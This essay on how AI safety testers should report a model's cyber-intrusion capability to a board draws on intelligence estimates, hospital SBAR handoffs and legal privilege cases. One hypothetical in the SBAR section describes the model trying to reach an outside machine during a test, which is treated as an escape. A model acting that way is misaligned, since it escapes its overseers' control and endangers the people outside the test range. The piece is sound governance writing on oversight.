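> Cyber testing of the new model is on schedule. The model failed four of ten exercises on a simplified network, and its improvement over the last model was not statistically significant. Safeguards will be in place by launch. The committee does not need to act.

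| Statement | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| "A 70% chance of breaking into a defended network" | One tester in five believes this. The middle estimate is 30%, and nobody has run the test. |
| "Criminals will use it to cause $500 million of damage" | This turns a harm the testers fear into a forecast. |
| "Our safeguards cannot stop them" | Nobody has tried to get past them. |
| "The board must cancel the launch" | The evidence supports a condition on the release, or perhaps a short delay. |
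| "Testing is on schedule" | It is, but the model has crossed a threshold and the reader still doesn't know. |
| "Failed four of ten exercises" | True, but four failures also mean six successes, one more than the threshold. |
| "Not statistically significant" | True by the usual convention, but directors will hear "no improvement". |
| "Safeguards will be in place" | This is a plan, and says nothing about whether the safeguards work. |
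| "Does not need to take any action" | Without a decision, the company could release the model before anyone tests the safeguards. |

A fact-checker would catch most of the hyped version. The dismissive version is harder to catch because its statements about the schedule, the failures and the statistics are all accurate. The chair can guard against this by requiring every opening to include the score, the threshold and the most important thing nobody has tested.

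### A true first sentence that misled people

The memo resembles the key judgements at the front of a National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies' formal joint assessment of a question. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules require such work to start with a clear main message. This format doesn't guarantee quality. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* reports that the Senate's intelligence committee found fault with most of the major key judgements in the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons.

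The agencies were much more careful with an estimate on Iran in November 2007, which ran to 140 pages and 1,500 source notes. Its key judgements opened with high confidence that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program". Treverton (2013) recounts in *CIA Support to Policymakers* that the finding held up for years but its wording caused a furore. A footnote explained that "program" meant weapon design and covert uranium work, not the declared uranium enrichment that the United States was trying to stop. The key judgements never explained that enrichment would also determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. President Bush called the language "eye-popping" and noted that momentum for new sanctions faded.

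The drafters put the halt first because their rules required them to highlight changed judgements, and because they were writing for officials who knew the subject. The president declassified the key judgements within days, and John Bolton, a former ambassador to the UN, asked why the halt came first if it wasn't the most important point. Treverton calls this criticism overheated "but not wrong", and concludes that the key judgements should at least have opened with a prominent warning about what the estimate did not cover.

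The testers would make the same mistake if they opened with the biggest change, from one completed exercise to six. They can check their first sentence by showing only that sentence to someone outside the team and asking what it means.

Bush's national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, later suggested a chart in which each question gets a slice sized by its importance, clearly showing how much the agencies know about it. In the invented company, one of the largest slices would be whether the safeguards work, and it would be empty. One sentence is enough to tell the board this, but drawing the chart could help a team that has written two pages about its test and one line about safeguards.

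### SBAR in hospitals

Hospitals use a shorter form called SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. *Impact of the communication and patient hand-off tool SBAR on patient safety* (Müller, Jürgens and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a phone call to a doctor. The caller reports that a patient is having trouble breathing (situation). He has chronic lung disease and has suddenly got worse (background). The caller hears no breath sounds on one side and suspects a collapsed lung (assessment), and asks the doctor to come immediately (recommendation).

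SBAR has no place for dissent, costs or the date of the next report, so it is too short for the committee's decision. It would suit the emergency call a tester must make if the model tries to leave the test range. The tester could tell the committee chair: "The model tried to reach an outside machine ten minutes ago. It was in an ordinary intrusion exercise, with its safeguards off. I don't know whether it got through, so I'm treating this as an escape. I've stopped every run, and nobody should restart them until you have the chief executive's reasons in writing."

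The evidence that SBAR helps patients is suggestive but weak. Müller and colleagues found 11 studies, which measured 26 outcomes such as falls and unplanned admissions to intensive care. Eight outcomes improved significantly and six did not change significantly. Another 11 appeared to improve and one to get worse, but the studies reported no statistical tests for these. In one of the better studies, the share of reported incidents due to communication breakdowns fell from 31% to 11%.

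The reviewers rated nine of the 11 studies weak. Most compared the same place before and after staff adopted SBAR, so something else could have caused the change. The one randomised trial, on telephone calls about blood-thinning drugs in nursing homes, was among the studies that found a significant improvement. Müller and colleagues call the overall evidence "moderate", which seems too favourable.

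AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a later review for the US government, concluded with low certainty that SBAR may improve patients' outcomes. It describes ten studies that measured these outcomes, but none also checked whether staff had communicated more clearly or used SBAR properly, so they could not show that clearer communication caused any improvement. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* (Lazzari and Rabottini, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from 29 studies, but almost all of these were cross-sectional, meaning they looked at a single point in time and could not show cause.

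AHRQ found better evidence, of moderate certainty, for a rival form called I-PASS, which ends with the recipient summarising the information back. Hospitals usually introduced I-PASS together with other measures, so those may explain some of the benefit. *When teamwork is not enough*, an October 2026 article, adds that such forms may have little effect where teams and organisations don't support their consistent use.

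None of this research involved boards. Müller and colleagues also warn that adopting a form without proven benefit may slow improvement, because people assume the problem is solved. A company shouldn't expect a memo template to make up for testers who are afraid to speak. The last step of I-PASS would still be easy to borrow, because it would take a director only a minute.

### Should staff recommend or only inform?

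Intelligence agencies traditionally inform without advising. ODNI forbids analysts to let policy preferences influence their judgements. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the goal as unvarnished information, whether or not it fits US policy. The Congressional Research Service (2008) notes that estimates don't usually consider the details of planned American initiatives.

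One reason for this restraint is that a tester who has recommended a delay has a motive to interpret the next test as supporting it. Testers also know little about the company's finances or its promises to customers. If their advice turns out to be too cautious, directors may start to distrust their evidence as well.

However, a director who can't judge a test may not know what to do about its result. Müller and colleagues note that SBAR encourages people to offer their own assessment and suggestion to someone more senior, which they might otherwise hesitate to do. In the road-salting experiments, people made the best decisions when they had both the advice and the probability. Withholding advice also doesn't protect staff from suspicion. The Iran estimate was an assessment, not a policy proposal, yet Bush wrote that he "certainly hoped" the analysts weren't trying to influence policy.

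On balance, technical staff should make a recommendation, provided that they agree on the findings first and limit their advice to safety. Management can add its own recommendation on commercial grounds. Directors can then reject the staff's advice without disputing the evidence, which is harder when advice and evidence are mixed together.

### Whether to show the model at work

A director who has never watched an intrusion may not understand what the model did, and a demonstration explains it faster than a page of text. But a live demonstration is a single run. If the model succeeds 60% of the time, there is a 40% chance that the directors will see it fail, which may leave them less worried than they should be. If they see it succeed, they may forget that it also fails. Staff would also be running a potentially dangerous model with its safeguards off just for the demonstration.

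Recordings of a success and a failure avoid most of these problems, especially if staff draw lots to choose them and show them after the directors have read the memo. A director who suspects that staff chose or edited the recordings to make a point can visit the testers and watch several runs in the test range.

### What executives may change

Executives sometimes have good reasons to edit the memo. They may spot a factual error, a detail that would help an attacker, or a legal claim that the testers aren't qualified to make. Specialists also often write badly for outsiders. But small edits can together weaken the warning.

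Hadley thought the agencies would have written the Iran estimate's key judgements very differently for the public, but felt unable to change them because Congress had the classified version and would have compared the two. The prospect of comparison prevented distortion, but it also prevented useful explanation. The invented company can prevent distortion and still leave room for explanation by allowing edits only before the testers sign. An executive may propose any change, and the testers may refuse it. If they can't agree, the chair receives the testers' text with the executive's objection attached.

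Someone other than an executive can also make the memo readable. According to Treverton, for a time in the 1990s the vice chairman of the council that produces the estimates wrote a "president's summary" with a few analysts. They promised to be faithful to the estimate but not to its structure. At the invented company, the risk committee's secretary could write the summary, with the testers approving the text.

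Testers who feel pressure to change a judgement need somewhere to complain. Intelligence analysts can go confidentially to an ombuds, an independent official who handles complaints about bias and politicisation. They normally have to try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures wouldn't keep the matter confidential. At the invented company, the internal auditors could handle testers' complaints.

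### Lawyers and the written record

In the United States, attorney–client privilege generally lets a company keep confidential legal advice, and its requests for that advice, out of court. Lawyers may therefore want to control what staff write. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) reports 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer's guidelines for reports included "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want a report to call a server vulnerable.

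Lawyers also frequently told investigators not to recommend better defences. The researchers conclude that these practices may stop companies from learning from attacks, but acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is.

The lawyers' fears are reasonable. *Privilege Under Pressure*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes growing legal challenges to the secrecy of technical reports on data breaches. Juries may also punish a company for weighing risks against costs. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service and found that they awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done such an analysis. The invented memo includes this kind of analysis, since its options compare $20 million in sales with a 4% chance of attacks.

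It is debatable how far the finding applies to real trials. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, Vidmar accuses the research programme that included Viscusi's work of error and overreaching. Even so, staff may decide not to write their frankest sentence if they expect to hear it read aloud in court.

Lawyers can create a different legal risk by intervening too much. In lawsuits over the effects of Meta's apps on teenagers, the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) considered four documents in which Meta's researchers discussed lawyers' advice. The judge noted that the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their research. One document concerned the researchers' planned presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

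The judge held that Meta could not use privilege to withhold the documents, under an exception for communications that further crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether misconduct had occurred. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

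Other courts have not settled the question. In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to overturn the order, finding no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief in favour of reversing it. That standard is hard to meet, so the appeals judges might have ruled differently themselves. A month earlier, a federal magistrate judge ruled that communications in which Meta's lawyers urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, as the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports. But Meta still had to hand over additional versions of the deck. According to the Daily Journal, another federal judge said that lawyers' legal advice is privileged but their business advice may not be.

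If a company softens a presentation on its lawyers' advice, an opponent may be able to compare the original and softened versions even without seeing the advice. The invented company would do better to treat the testers' memo as an ordinary business record and keep its lawyers' advice in a separate document. The testers can use a restricted annex for technical details that would help an attacker. They should keep the comparison of costs, because directors can't choose sensibly without it. A company that has considered other people's losses is also in a better position than one that counted only its own.

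Treverton advises intelligence agencies to assume that their key judgements will become public and to give enough context that nobody can easily misuse a sentence, but without "pulling punches or sugarcoating bad news". Schwarcz and colleagues also propose changing the law to protect the confidentiality of investigations, whether or not lawyers run them, and to require companies to disclose specific evidence about an attack.

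### Questions for the testers

The chair can begin the call with a few minutes of silent reading, since someone will not have read the memo. After the testers with the highest and lowest estimates speak, the directors can ask questions that need no technical training.

| Question | An answer that should worry the director |
|---|---|
| What did the model do, and what have you not tested? | A description of a possible catastrophe, or of the testing schedule |
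| What did you expect before the test? | "About this", with nothing in writing |
| Who has shown that the safeguards work? | "They'll be ready by launch" |
| Who disagrees, and why? | "Nobody", from a team that never gave separate estimates |
| Did anyone ask you to change this memo? | A glance at the chief executive |
| What happens if we decide nothing today? | "We can come back to it", when the release date is fixed |

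Before the committee votes, a director without a technical background should summarise the finding and the proposed decision in their own words. If the director says "the model can hack hospitals, so we're cancelling", the testers can correct the director's understanding of both.

Someone will probably ask, "Is it safe?" A tester could answer, "We can't tell you that yet. The model has crossed the line where our rules require stronger safeguards, and nobody has tested those safeguards. We'll know more on day 17, and we wouldn't release the model before then." A plain "yes" would claim more than anyone knows, "no" would suggest that the testers had shown the model to be dangerous in the real world, and "nothing is completely safe" would avoid the question.

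Even if skilled testers later fail to get past the safeguards, staff should state the limits of their answer: "We think the public version is safe enough to release. That judgement doesn't cover what a thief could do with a stolen copy." They should also make clear that "safe enough" depends on how much risk is acceptable, which the directors still have to decide.

### What the minutes should record

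The minutes should have attached the version of the testers' memo that the committee read. They should also record the options the directors considered and any advice they rejected, with their reasons. For the day 3 call, the entry could be: "The committee decided not to release the model on day 21 unless members have seen the results of attempts to get past the safeguards. One tester asked for an immediate postponement. The committee declined, because the tests due on day 17 may change the decision. The head of safety is responsible for delivering the results."

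This entry would let a director check on day 17 whether the reason still applied. It would also protect the dissenting tester, since nobody could later claim the team had been unanimous.

### Updating, withdrawing and closing a warning

Intelligence agencies can issue a "Memorandum to Holders" to update an estimate with new information without reassessing the whole subject. The testers' report on day 17 should work the same way, going to everyone who received the first memo and beginning with what has changed. If the safeguards have held, the testers could write: "We now support release because the safeguards stopped every serious attempt to get past them. The model succeeded in one of five exercises against a security team. Five exercises are too few to give a reliable success rate."

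If the tests are late, the committee needs to know before the deadline. In 2007, important new information arrived as the agencies were finishing the Iran estimate, so they postponed it. Officials met several members of Congress in the following weeks. The people waiting for the estimate were unhappy, but the new information led the agencies to change one of their main judgements.

Staff should withdraw a warning if its evidence turns out to be wrong. Suppose someone later finds published solutions to three of the six exercises the model completed. Its score on the remaining exercises would be three out of seven, below the threshold. The withdrawal should explain the error and state what is still true, which in this case is that the model is close enough to the threshold for the committee to receive a note. The chair should thank the testers for the correction, because if they lose standing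 by withdrawing a warning, they will wait longer before sending the next one.

The warning stays open after the model is released, since the first evidence of real misuse can only come then. The committee could keep it open for three months, with a monthly count of attempts to use the model for intrusions and of how many got past the safeguards. Only the committee should be able to close the warning, and the minutes should list the events that would reopen it, such as a gap in the safeguards, a theft of the model or an upgrade that makes the model better at intrusion.
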